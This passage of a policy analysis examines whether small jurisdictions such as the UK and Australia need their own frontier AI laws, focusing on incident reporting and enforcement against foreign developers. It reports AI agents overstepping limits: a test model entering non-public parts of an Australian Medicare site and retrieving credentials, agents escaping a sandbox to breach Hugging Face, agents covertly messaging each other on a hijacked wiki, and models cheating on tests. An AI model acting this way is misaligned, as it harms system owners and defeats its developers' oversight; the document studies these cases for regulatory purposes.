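Supporters of the argument can also cite practical reasons for a small country to hold back, such as a lack of qualified people. Meyers wrote that both the UK and the EU had a "massive shortage" of workers with AI skills. If a UK regulator hires engineers to repeat the AI Office's checks, those engineers are not available for other work, such as finding weaknesses in the government's computer systems. Meyers expected supervision to need fewer specialists than direct testing, and to let the UK and EU authorities share their findings.

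The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written with people from industry, universities and civil society, confirms that many UK regulators lacked money, powers and technical expertise. The government had given them £10 million to prepare for AI, compared with £400 million for the AI Safety Institute until the end of the decade. The paper did not treat this as a reason to avoid legislation, and recommended that any narrow law on frontier AI should aim to build up the state's capacity to regulate. This answers the objection only in part, since a law can provide money and powers faster than it can produce experts.

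A second set of rules also creates work for developers, even if they don't have to change their models. For example, they may have to report the same incident to another authority. The Tony Blair Institute pointed out that many leading developers had already signed several sets of voluntary commitments, and it urged the UK to stay as consistent as possible with the EU and the US.

Small countries also have little bargaining power. The UK is larger than most followers, yet *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) concluded that it lacked the US's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. The paper quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as saying he was dealing with companies that outspent the entire British state on innovation, and calling for "a sense of humility". Google DeepMind is based in London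 but has belonged to a US company since 2014. In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that Britain depends on US and Chinese models and that regulation already delays its access to them. In the formula, weak bargaining power lowers *e* because developers have less to fear from the regulator. It also raises *C* if developers respond by releasing products late.

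These problems are worst in very small jurisdictions. In *When the framework doesn't fit*, Deasey-Weinstein describes the Cayman Islands, where she leads the AI work of the national digital strategy. The territory has 89,000 people, a small civil service and no dedicated AI regulator. She thinks creating one at that scale would be illogical and wants to train existing bodies instead, such as the ombudsman and the financial services regulator, which already works with risk-based rules. She notes that even the EU, which set aside roughly €1 billion to implement and enforce its Act, fell behind schedule. Only 8 of its 27 member states had designated a single point of contact.

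Most of these delays concern the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which need authorities in every member state. The model rules need fewer officials because they cover only a handful of developers, which the AI Office supervises centrally. A small country that copied only the model rules would avoid much of the administrative burden that Deasey-Weinstein describes. It would still need a few people who can judge a frontier developer's safety work, and such people are scarce everywhere. Deasey-Weinstein does not ask for lower standards for small states, and she thinks they can move faster than large ones. In the Cayman Islands, all the relevant decision-makers can meet in one room and try out an approach within months.

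Governments with larger administrations, such as Switzerland's in 2025, have also preferred to make targeted changes to existing laws rather than copy the EU Act. A country that does this can rely on the larger market's rules for general model safety and still legislate where it finds a gap.

### The UK's record since 2024

The UK has more technical capacity than most followers. Its testing institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has about eight times the annual budget of its US counterpart, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The UK is therefore a useful test of what a well-equipped country can obtain without a law.

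Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The Tony Blair Institute cited press reports that the planned bill would make the developers' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and give the testing institute more independence from the government.

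In November 2024, Kyle said that he would legislate within a year, but the bill did not appear. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, recounts that by February 2025 anonymous Labour sources were telling The Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration. Ritchie and colleagues mention another possible reason, the fear that foreign companies would invest elsewhere. In March 2026, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* complained that after 20 months there was still neither a bill nor a consultation.

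Neither reason is the one Meyers discussed. In these accounts, ministers postponed a law they had said was needed, largely out of concern about the US government and US companies, and not because they had concluded that EU rules already protected people in the UK well enough. The UK's inaction is therefore weak evidence that its government accepts the argument from the Brussels effect.

#### Testing without a legal right of access

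The UK relies on voluntary agreements instead of a law. Major developers let its AI Security Institute test models before release to assess their capabilities and risks. This gives the government information that the EU's rules do not provide to countries outside the EU.

The arrangement came under strain in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving the institute access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

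Later that month, the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* attributes this to a Politico report that a British official confirmed. On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. The institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked about future access, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

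It is unclear whether a UK law would have prevented the interruption. It could have made access for the institute a condition of selling a model in the UK. But if that condition conflicted with a request from the developer's own government, the developer might have kept the model out of the UK. A law that applied only to models on general sale might also have failed to cover Mythos 5.1, which went to selected partners.

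A law could even put the existing access at risk. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said in September that the institute's special access to American models was partly why the government would want to stay "in lock step with the United States". He still wanted the UK to seek an agreement with Washington on mandatory testing of frontier models, as Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports.

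#### Calls for a UK law

Others also want the UK to legislate, though they disagree about what the law should do. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator that would oversee the most advanced AI development according to general principles. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to each system's risks. The public appears to favour regulation too. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* cites 2025 YouGov polling in which nearly four in five Britons supported creating an AI regulator.

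The most far-reaching proposal is a ban on the pursuit of superintelligence, or AI that is smarter than humans. LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) calls for such a ban in UK law, with the AI Security Institute as a possible regulator. The EU Act contains no such ban, so compliance with EU rules cannot substitute for one, and *r* is zero. The difficulty is with *e*, because most frontier developers train their models in other countries. Reaching them would require an international prohibition, and the article also calls for the UK to lead negotiations on one.

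A UK company that sells a model in the EU has to comply with the EU AI Act whether or not Parliament copies it. Some arguments for legislating are weak because they overlook this. PoliticsHome's *The government should lean into the new EU AI Act* (2024), by the risk consultant Megha Kumar, claims that following the EU's example would give UK developers quick access to the EU market. Copying the Act might make their work simpler at home, but it would not by itself open the EU market.

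Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) makes a similar prediction to Meyers but draws the opposite conclusion. It warns that while the UK hesitates, the EU Act will become the standard for companies that work across borders, and the UK will lose its say in global norms. Meyers doubted the need for UK rules because of this same spread of EU rules. The two positions are compatible if a UK law would do little for safety at home but give the government more influence abroad, which the formula counts under *N*.

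#### The position in December 2026

The UK government has kept open the option of legislating and used it to press developers. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that UK officials told developers the country expected full visibility over new models and threatened to legislate if necessary. In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, ITPro reported.

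A week later, ministers put forward an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services from attack. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith reads a new government clause in the same bill as far broader, allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. A developer could fall under the bill if, say, an energy company used its model and the developer counted as a critical supplier.

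If Smith is right, the UK could gain some powers over model developers through a cybersecurity law, without passing the AI bill that Labour promised. The cybersecurity bill had not become law by 1 December, when 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* said the government "will pass" it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

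Burnham wants international agreement before national legislation. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that he would use the UK's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in November 2027. The compact's four aims are human control over AI, openness and prompt incident reporting by developers, independent checks on how they manage risks, and developing AI for beneficial purposes. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham thought governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit, but that his government had set no timetable for an AI bill.

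The compact also needs the support of the United States, whose president told the United Nations in September that he "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. Until there is an agreement or a UK law, people in the UK depend on what developers do to satisfy larger markets and on the access they choose, or are allowed, to give the institute.

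## Who is told when a model causes an incident abroad

People outside the EU can benefit from its safety rules without a law of their own, but incident reports go only to the authorities that the rules name. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into a government website in Australia. Australia had no model rules of its own, so it relied on foreign laws and the developer's goodwill for notice of the incident.

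### The Medicare incident

Services Australia, the agency that administers Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, ran a website where researchers could look up aggregate Medicare statistics. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's account, OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, expecting it to use published statistics. Instead, the model got into non-public parts of the website, ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server.

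The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI says the model did not access individual patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), Bot Mutiny's compilation of press coverage, cautions that nobody has independently confirmed that personal records were safe, and that neither OpenAI nor the government has released the model's activity logs.

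It is disputed whether the model hacked the site. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, found signs that the site let visitors without an account do at least part of what the model did. But The Record published its analysis before OpenAI disclosed that the model had run commands and retrieved credentials.

In November, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. The timeline below comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on those documents. All dates are in Australian time.

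| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gets into the Medicare statistics website (18 June in the United States) |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check of the inbox |
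| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's digital intelligence agency) and takes the website offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

The email arrived 83 days after the model got into the website. News reports usually give 84 because they count from the American date. For the first 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what had happened. It found out by reviewing billions of old training and test runs after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. In its public statement, OpenAI dates the discovery only to "mid-August".

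OpenAI chose to wait the other 29 days. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the delay had been a mistake and that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and said Altman did not mention the incident.

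The email was also incomplete. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company later said the model had retrieved some. The change may simply reflect a longer investigation, but on 18 September officials sent the responsible minister a briefing that repeated the earlier version. The EU's code of practice addresses this problem by requiring regular updates and a final report. OpenAI had no such obligation to Australia, though it offered to brief Services Australia and provide evidence.

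OpenAI also decided for itself which agencies to tell. Its review found its models had been active on three other Australian government websites. OpenAI notified the Victorian health department on 10 September and a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September. It did not notify the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, until 24 September. OpenAI's models had tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls, and had downloaded figures that appear to have been public. OpenAI explained that this activity did not meet its disclosure thresholds. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI did not state those thresholds in its public apology.

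### Whether California's law required a report

Neither California nor the EU appears to have had a rule that clearly covered the Medicare incident. The best guide to California's SB 53 is an analysis of the more serious July incident. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

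Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that SB 53 arguably did not require OpenAI to report even this intrusion. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and the intrusion hurt nobody. Only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, could apply.

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by bypassing its restrictions, although the public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The exception for tests meant to provoke deception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to satisfy was that the incident must demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An intrusion that caused limited financial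 damage and no injuries is far less serious than the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the statute is meant to address.

The Medicare incident is even further from the threshold. Nobody was injured, and the model got around the Australian government's barriers, whereas the fourth category concerns a model that deceives its own developer. Access to a statistics website also seems unlikely to demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe than the attack on Hugging Face did.

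Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law gives foreign governments no right to see such reports. The law also requires developers to report imminent risks to life within 24 hours to an authority "with jurisdiction", which might conceivably be a foreign one, but this incident posed no such risk.

Arnold and Llerena object that conditions like these put things in the wrong order, because reports are meant to give regulators the information they often need to tell whether a model deceived its developer or whether an incident points to a larger danger. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents exactly as SB 53 does, so both states have the same gap.

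### Whether EU law required a report

The EU AI Act might not have applied to the model. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the duty to report serious incidents begins once a developer places a model on the market. The Commission reads this broadly enough to include some internal models, but probably not an experimental one that was looking up Australian health spending while OpenAI tested it.

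The Hugging Face case is less clear. OpenAI said that an internal model it had never released was chiefly responsible, but Arnold and Llerena note that agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not limited to internal research, also took part.

Even if OpenAI had already been selling the Medicare model in the EU, the incident would have had to count as "serious" under the Act. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health. The website went offline only because Services Australia chose to take it down, so there was no serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The files the model wrote to the server hardly amount to serious harm to property. If the model had read patients' records, one could argue that it had infringed their fundamental rights, but the Act refers to EU law on fundamental rights, and these patients were in Australia.

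The code of practice has a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which seems to fit better. A model that gets into non-public parts of a government server has caused a cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense of the term. It is less clear whether the breach was serious. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and the briefing for the minister stated that the incident had no regulatory implications.

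#### The report on the German wiki

However, OpenAI has reported to the European Commission at least one incident that does not clearly meet the definition. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki, where they wrote roughly 18,000 posts over two months and passed messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Commission later said it had received an incident report but would not say when.

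Nobody has said publicly which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. TNW points out that the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any of the code's deadlines applied. OpenAI may have decided that the incident was serious after all, or it may have filed a report to be safe. It had good reason to be careful, because the Commission can fine it.

This suggests a reporting law can produce more reports than its wording requires. A copy of the EU's rules might have had a similar effect in Australia, if OpenAI had taken the Australian regulator as seriously as it takes the Commission. But one report with an unknown date is weak evidence, and OpenAI also notified Services Australia, which had no power over it. The Commission may simply have received a more detailed account, since its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said developers had to be "quite precise and accurate" about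 their planned measures.

Relying on the larger markets' rules therefore left Australia with no right to be told about an incident on its own government's website. Copying either law word for word might not have helped much. A copy of SB 53 would probably not have required a report, and under a copy of the EU Act, OpenAI would have had two good arguments against having to file one: the model was not on the market, and the incident was not serious.

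### What a deadline would have changed

An Australian law that clearly covered the incident would have required OpenAI to report it sooner. The table shows the latest date a notice could have been due under each of three deadlines, counted from 12 August. OpenAI may have discovered the incident slightly earlier, which would have made the notice due earlier too.

| Deadline after discovery | Notice due by | Days before OpenAI's actual email |
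|---|---|---|
| 72 hours, as in New York's RAISE Act | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days, as in the EU code for serious cybersecurity breaches | 17 August | 24 |
| 15 days, as in California's SB 53 | 27 August | 14 |

This matters because the flaw in the website remained open until Services Australia took the site down on 15 September, and anyone else who found it before then could have used it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours with the arrival of AI, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is right, even a 72-hour deadline leaves attackers plenty of time, though far less than a month does.

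None of these deadlines would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew about the incident, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. TNW makes the same criticism of the EU's rules after the German wiki case, in which neither OpenAI nor the AI Office discovered what the agents were doing. To shorten this part of the delay, a law would have to require developers to monitor their models during training and testing. Such a duty could spread from a larger market without any action by Australia, because a developer that monitors its training runs properly will notice intrusions in any country. OpenAI has since promised more monitoring during training and is checking its agents' tests as far back as November 2025 for other breaches.

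The Australian government also caused some of the delay. Services Australia took more than five days to confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, and the news took nine days to reach the AI Safety Institute. On 19 September, a minister's adviser asked the agency whether it had involved the institute yet, and it said no. The government could fix much of this without legislation by deciding in advance which agencies need to know and by giving developers a contact point staffed around the clock, though the contact point only helps if developers choose to use it.

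#### Telling the victim and telling the regulator

Services Australia needed to know about the flaw quickly so that it could close it. A regulator needs enough detail to judge what the model did, why the developer's safeguards failed and whether the incident could happen again. The reporting duties in SB 53 and the EU Act are designed to meet the regulator's need. They require developers to inform public authorities, which may have no connection with the organisation whose systems the model entered.

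Arnold and Llerena suggest that a law could require a simple notice first and a full report after the developer has dealt with the incident. They think many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face intrusion, may not need a rapid report to the authorities. That makes sense for a regulator studying the incident, particularly when the victim already knows about it, as Hugging Face did. But Services Australia did not know about its incident. For a country whose own systems may be the target, a short, immediate notice to the victim is probably more useful than a detailed report to a regulator a few weeks later.

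### The reporting rules Australia is planning

After OpenAI's email, the Australian government commissioned a "rapid review" of its arrangements for such incidents. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet carried it out with several other agencies, including Services Australia and the AI Safety Institute. On 10 November, the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but did not release the findings behind them.

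According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the third recommendation is that the government consider making safety reports compulsory and setting a time limit for them. The reports would cover at least "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The Medicare case fits both descriptions, since misaligned behaviour here means a model acting in ways its developer did not intend, and an agentic cyber incident is an intrusion carried out by an AI agent.

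The review's recommendations create no duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, although some press coverage treats mandatory reporting as settled. Ministers have gone further than the review, saying in a joint statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* that planned legislation on AI standards would impose safety and security duties on "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia". These duties would include "rapid" disclosure of incidents, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not said how many hours or days "rapid" means.

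Two features of these plans would close the gaps that the Medicare case exposed. First, the recommendation does not make reporting depend on harm, so a developer could not avoid reporting an incident on the grounds that nobody was hurt. Second, the ministers' statement refers to companies that operate in Australia, whereas the EU's reporting duty depends on whether a particular model is on the market. If the legislation keeps the ministers' wording, a company that sells any model in Australia might have to report what its unreleased models do there.

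A definition this broad could produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every such attempt counts as misaligned behaviour, developers would have to send Australia an enormous number of reports about events unconnected to the country, and a small regulator could easily miss the important ones. Parliament could avoid this by limiting the duty to cases where a model gets into a system in Australia without permission. It would also have to decide whether to include failed attempts, such as those at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

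Arnold and Llerena favour a broad definition of an incident, as long as the reports are short. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or that show a failure of safety or security. They would also let the regulator adjust the definition over time, since some kinds of incident become less informative once people understand them.

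#### Protection for companies that report

HeadTopics reports that companies which notify the government in time will probably receive some protection from penalties. The Medicare case shows why, since OpenAI discovered the incident only by reviewing its old records. A company that expects punishment for what it finds has less reason to look, and the government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI systems. Arnold and Llerena similarly note that voluntary disclosure exposes open companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones, and they suggest that laws could let companies combine and anonymise their reports.

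Anonymous or combined reports would have been little use to Services Australia, which needed to know which server had a flaw. Protection from penalties is more useful here, but if it covered everything connected with a reported incident, a developer could test carelessly and avoid penalties by reporting the incident promptly. A narrower version would rule out penalties based on the report itself but leave the developer liable for inadequate safeguards. The government has not yet said which version it prefers.

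#### Whether developers' promises are enough

In its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI says it will immediately notify those affected by a breach and send them regular updates. If it keeps this promise, Australia will get most of what a reporting law would provide, at least from OpenAI. The company also offers to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such incidents.

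But OpenAI made the promise after a scandal, and other developers may not have made the same one. OpenAI can also change its policy or decide that an incident falls below its thresholds. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. This makes it harder to argue that such a duty would burden them heavily, although they may disagree with the details.

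### Whether governments could share reports instead

Australia could also try to get the information from other governments. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that have confidentiality agreements with them. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States and its close allies share selected information about AI security incidents, and argue that this would cost little once the reports exist. Australia would need to negotiate an agreement, but it would not need a statute or a regulator able to confront a foreign company.

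For some purposes, this would be better than a local law. Australia has an interest in knowing about incidents abroad, such as the German wiki case, because the same developers' models may behave the same way in Australia. A duty to report incidents that occur in Australia would not provide that information, and having every country demand its own report on every incident worldwide would be wasteful.

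Relying on the Commission to share reports would not have worked well for the Medicare incident. The Commission can only share what it receives, and OpenAI probably had no duty to report the incident to it. Article 78(5) also allows sharing but does not require it, so officials in Brussels would have had to notice that a report concerned Australia and decide to pass it on. If the developer took the full 15 days that the EU code allows for some kinds of harm, the Australian government would hear about the incident only after that.

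The route through the United States is less certain. California can share incident reports with the federal government, which would have to decide whether to tell Australia. California's annual summary of incidents will be anonymised and will come too late to help anyone close a security flaw. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what the authorities can share from developers' assessments of their internal models, which might include experimental ones like the model that got into the Medicare website.

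The larger markets could fix some of these problems by broadening their definitions of an incident and agreeing to pass on urgent reports immediately, which would make a separate Australian rule less valuable. Until they do, the developer is likely to be the first to know that its model has entered a system in Australia, and only a duty owed directly to Australia would require it to tell anyone there.

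## Whether a small jurisdiction can enforce rules against a foreign developer

Even if OpenAI had reported the Medicare incident promptly, Australia would still have had no AI regulator with the power to demand the model's activity logs, inspect the company's testing or fine it. To hold a developer accountable, a jurisdiction needs more than notice:

- a legal duty that the developer owes to that jurisdiction;
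- the power to demand documents and access to models;
- a body with the staff to investigate;
- a penalty that the government can actually collect;
- a way for injured people to sue.

The table shows how much of this the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 give to people who live elsewhere.

| Part of accountability | What the larger markets' laws give non-residents | What is left for a local law |
|---|---|---|
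| Legal duty | Safer models, where developers apply the same measures everywhere | A duty to manage risks to the local population |
| Documents and access | Published safety frameworks, and whatever a foreign authority chooses to share | A right to demand logs, test results and access |
| Investigation | An inquiry if the event may also have broken EU or Californian law | An inquiry into harm that occurred only locally |
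| Penalty | Some deterrence, since a fine in Brussels may change conduct worldwide | A penalty for breaking a local duty |
| Compensation | None under either law | A right to sue in local courts |

A foreign regulator can punish a developer severely and still leave these gaps. If the European Commission fined OpenAI for poor security, people in Australia might get a safer model, but the Australian government couldn't ask the Commission to investigate the Medicare website.

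Injured people can sue without an AI law. An Australian, for example, could sue a developer in California for negligence, although this is expensive and the judge may dismiss the case if an Australian court is better placed to hear it. The victim could also sue in Australia and ask a California court to enforce the judgment. California's statute on foreign money judgments allows this if the Australian court had jurisdiction over the company. But the statute excludes fines and other penalties, so an injured person may find it easier to collect from a developer in California than the Australian government would.

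### Australia's turn to mandatory rules

Until 2026, Australia relied mainly on voluntary AI standards and on laws that apply to any technology. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against mandatory guardrails for AI because they might discourage innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026). The National AI Plan of December 2025 did not propose general binding rules for model developers. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources promised to apply "fit-for-purpose legislation" and to introduce targeted laws where needed.

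Critics had already argued that this left nobody responsible for the models themselves. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release for a study that drew on 64 experts, said the vast majority found current laws inadequate for all five AI threats they assessed. Greg Sadler, the study's lead author, accepted that the medicines regulator should oversee AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator AI in aircraft. He was concerned about risks that originate with the developer, which a local business can't fix. He compared making Australian businesses responsible for those risks to telling drivers to install their own airbags. The study came from people campaigning for regulation, so its survey is weaker evidence than its argument about who can control the risk.

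The government changed course on 15 July 2026, before it knew of OpenAI's intrusion. The Prime Minister of Australia's official release, *AI in Australia's interests*, announced national AI standards that parliament would make law early the next year. The standards mostly covered AI training, artists' rights and data centres, which would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently. The release listed no safety duties for frontier developers. But in his speech that day, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese warned against leaving national sovereignty and security "to the control of foreign monopolies", as Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* (2026) took the speech as a clear signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions. In August, Albanese discussed the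 plan with state and territory leaders, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026) repeated the aim of developing national laws by early 2027.

#### The six duties

Duties for frontier developers followed on 10 November, together with the review of the Medicare incident. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the government's proposal. Frontier AI companies that operate in Australia would have to:

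- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties" and work with the Australian AI Safety Institute. When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) announced the institute, its planned tasks already included technical assessments. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, officials said the institute would carry out the independent evaluations. The regulator could therefore use the institute's expertise instead of hiring its own model testers.

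If parliament passes the proposal, Australia will have a local duty, a right to evaluate models, an enforcement body and penalties. None of the six duties gives injured people a right to sue, and the list doesn't include a general power to demand documents, though the legislation may well do so.

#### What the government has not decided

No draft law accompanied the announcement. As Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reported, the government was still writing the bills that would create the regulator. Piper Alderman lists the main open questions:

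- *Who is covered*: the government has not said whether it will define a frontier company by training computation, model capability, revenue or something else.
- *Which incidents count*: the terms "serious risk" and "incident" have no definition yet.
- *How fast companies must report*: Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke wants reports to come "immediately", as White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, quotes him, but there is still no deadline.
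- *How large the penalties are*: they might apply to directors and senior officers as well as to companies.
- *When the duties begin*: the government has given no start date.

A parliamentary committee's final report has since filled in some of the details with 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. They include clear reporting deadlines, penalties, more money for the institute and evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. The report also suggests how those evaluators could reach companies that train their models offshore. The committee would bar regulators from penalising a company based on information it had to report about a possible unauthorised intrusion, but regulators could still investigate independently and penalise what they find. The recommendations do not change the law by themselves.

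The proposal may survive a change of government. HeadTopics reports that the opposition Coalition welcomed the new safeguards and said it was working constructively on them, but stressed that they should not stifle innovation.

### The proposed offence of failing to prevent harm

The Medicare review also recommended that the government consider changes to criminal law. One option is a new offence for companies whose models behave harmfully, if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Another is criminal punishment for the worst breaches of regulation. The government accepted the recommendation, which commits it to considering these options but not to passing either.

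Nobody has established whether it was a crime for OpenAI's agent to get into the Medicare data. HeadTopics, which uses AI to help compile stories from other outlets, reported that the agent did so "without breaking any current law", but no court has ruled on this. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically not broken the law. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution, according to Information Age.

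A prosecutor would probably have trouble proving intent. Hacking laws are written for people who know they are entering a computer without permission. A model cannot be a defendant, and OpenAI says the intrusion was unintentional. Burke hinted at this problem when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Liability for an offence of failing to prevent harm depends on what the company did beforehand, so prosecutors don't have to prove intent. Australia has had a similar offence for bribery of foreign officials since 2024, under which a company can be guilty if an associate pays a bribe and the company lacked adequate procedures to prevent it. For AI, the court would have to decide which precautions were reasonable for a model whose behaviour even its developer can't fully predict. If parliament leaves this vague, even cautious developers won't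 know how to comply, and careless ones will find it easier to argue that their precautions were reasonable.

A criminal fine is also hard to collect from a company abroad. A conviction might still deter more than a regulator's fine, because it can damage a company's reputation and its chances of winning public contracts. If the offence extended to executives, those who live in Australia or travel there would have a personal reason to comply.

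### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has some of the features that Australia is considering. Article 4 applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so a developer in San Francisco can fall under it without an office in Seoul.

Article 32 contains the rules closest to those on frontier models. It applies to AI systems trained with more computation than a threshold the government sets by decree, currently 10^26 operations, the same as in SB 53. A system must also meet the decree's conditions on how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. A company covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

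#### The domestic representative

Under Article 36, large foreign AI companies with no address or place of business in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative and tell the ministry who it is. The decree covers companies that meet any one of several size tests, such as total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about €700 million) in the previous year, or an average of at least a million daily users in South Korea. The representative submits the company's safety results to the ministry and helps the company meet its duties for "high-impact" systems, those used in sensitive areas such as healthcare and hiring. If the representative breaks these rules, the Act treats the violation as the company's own.

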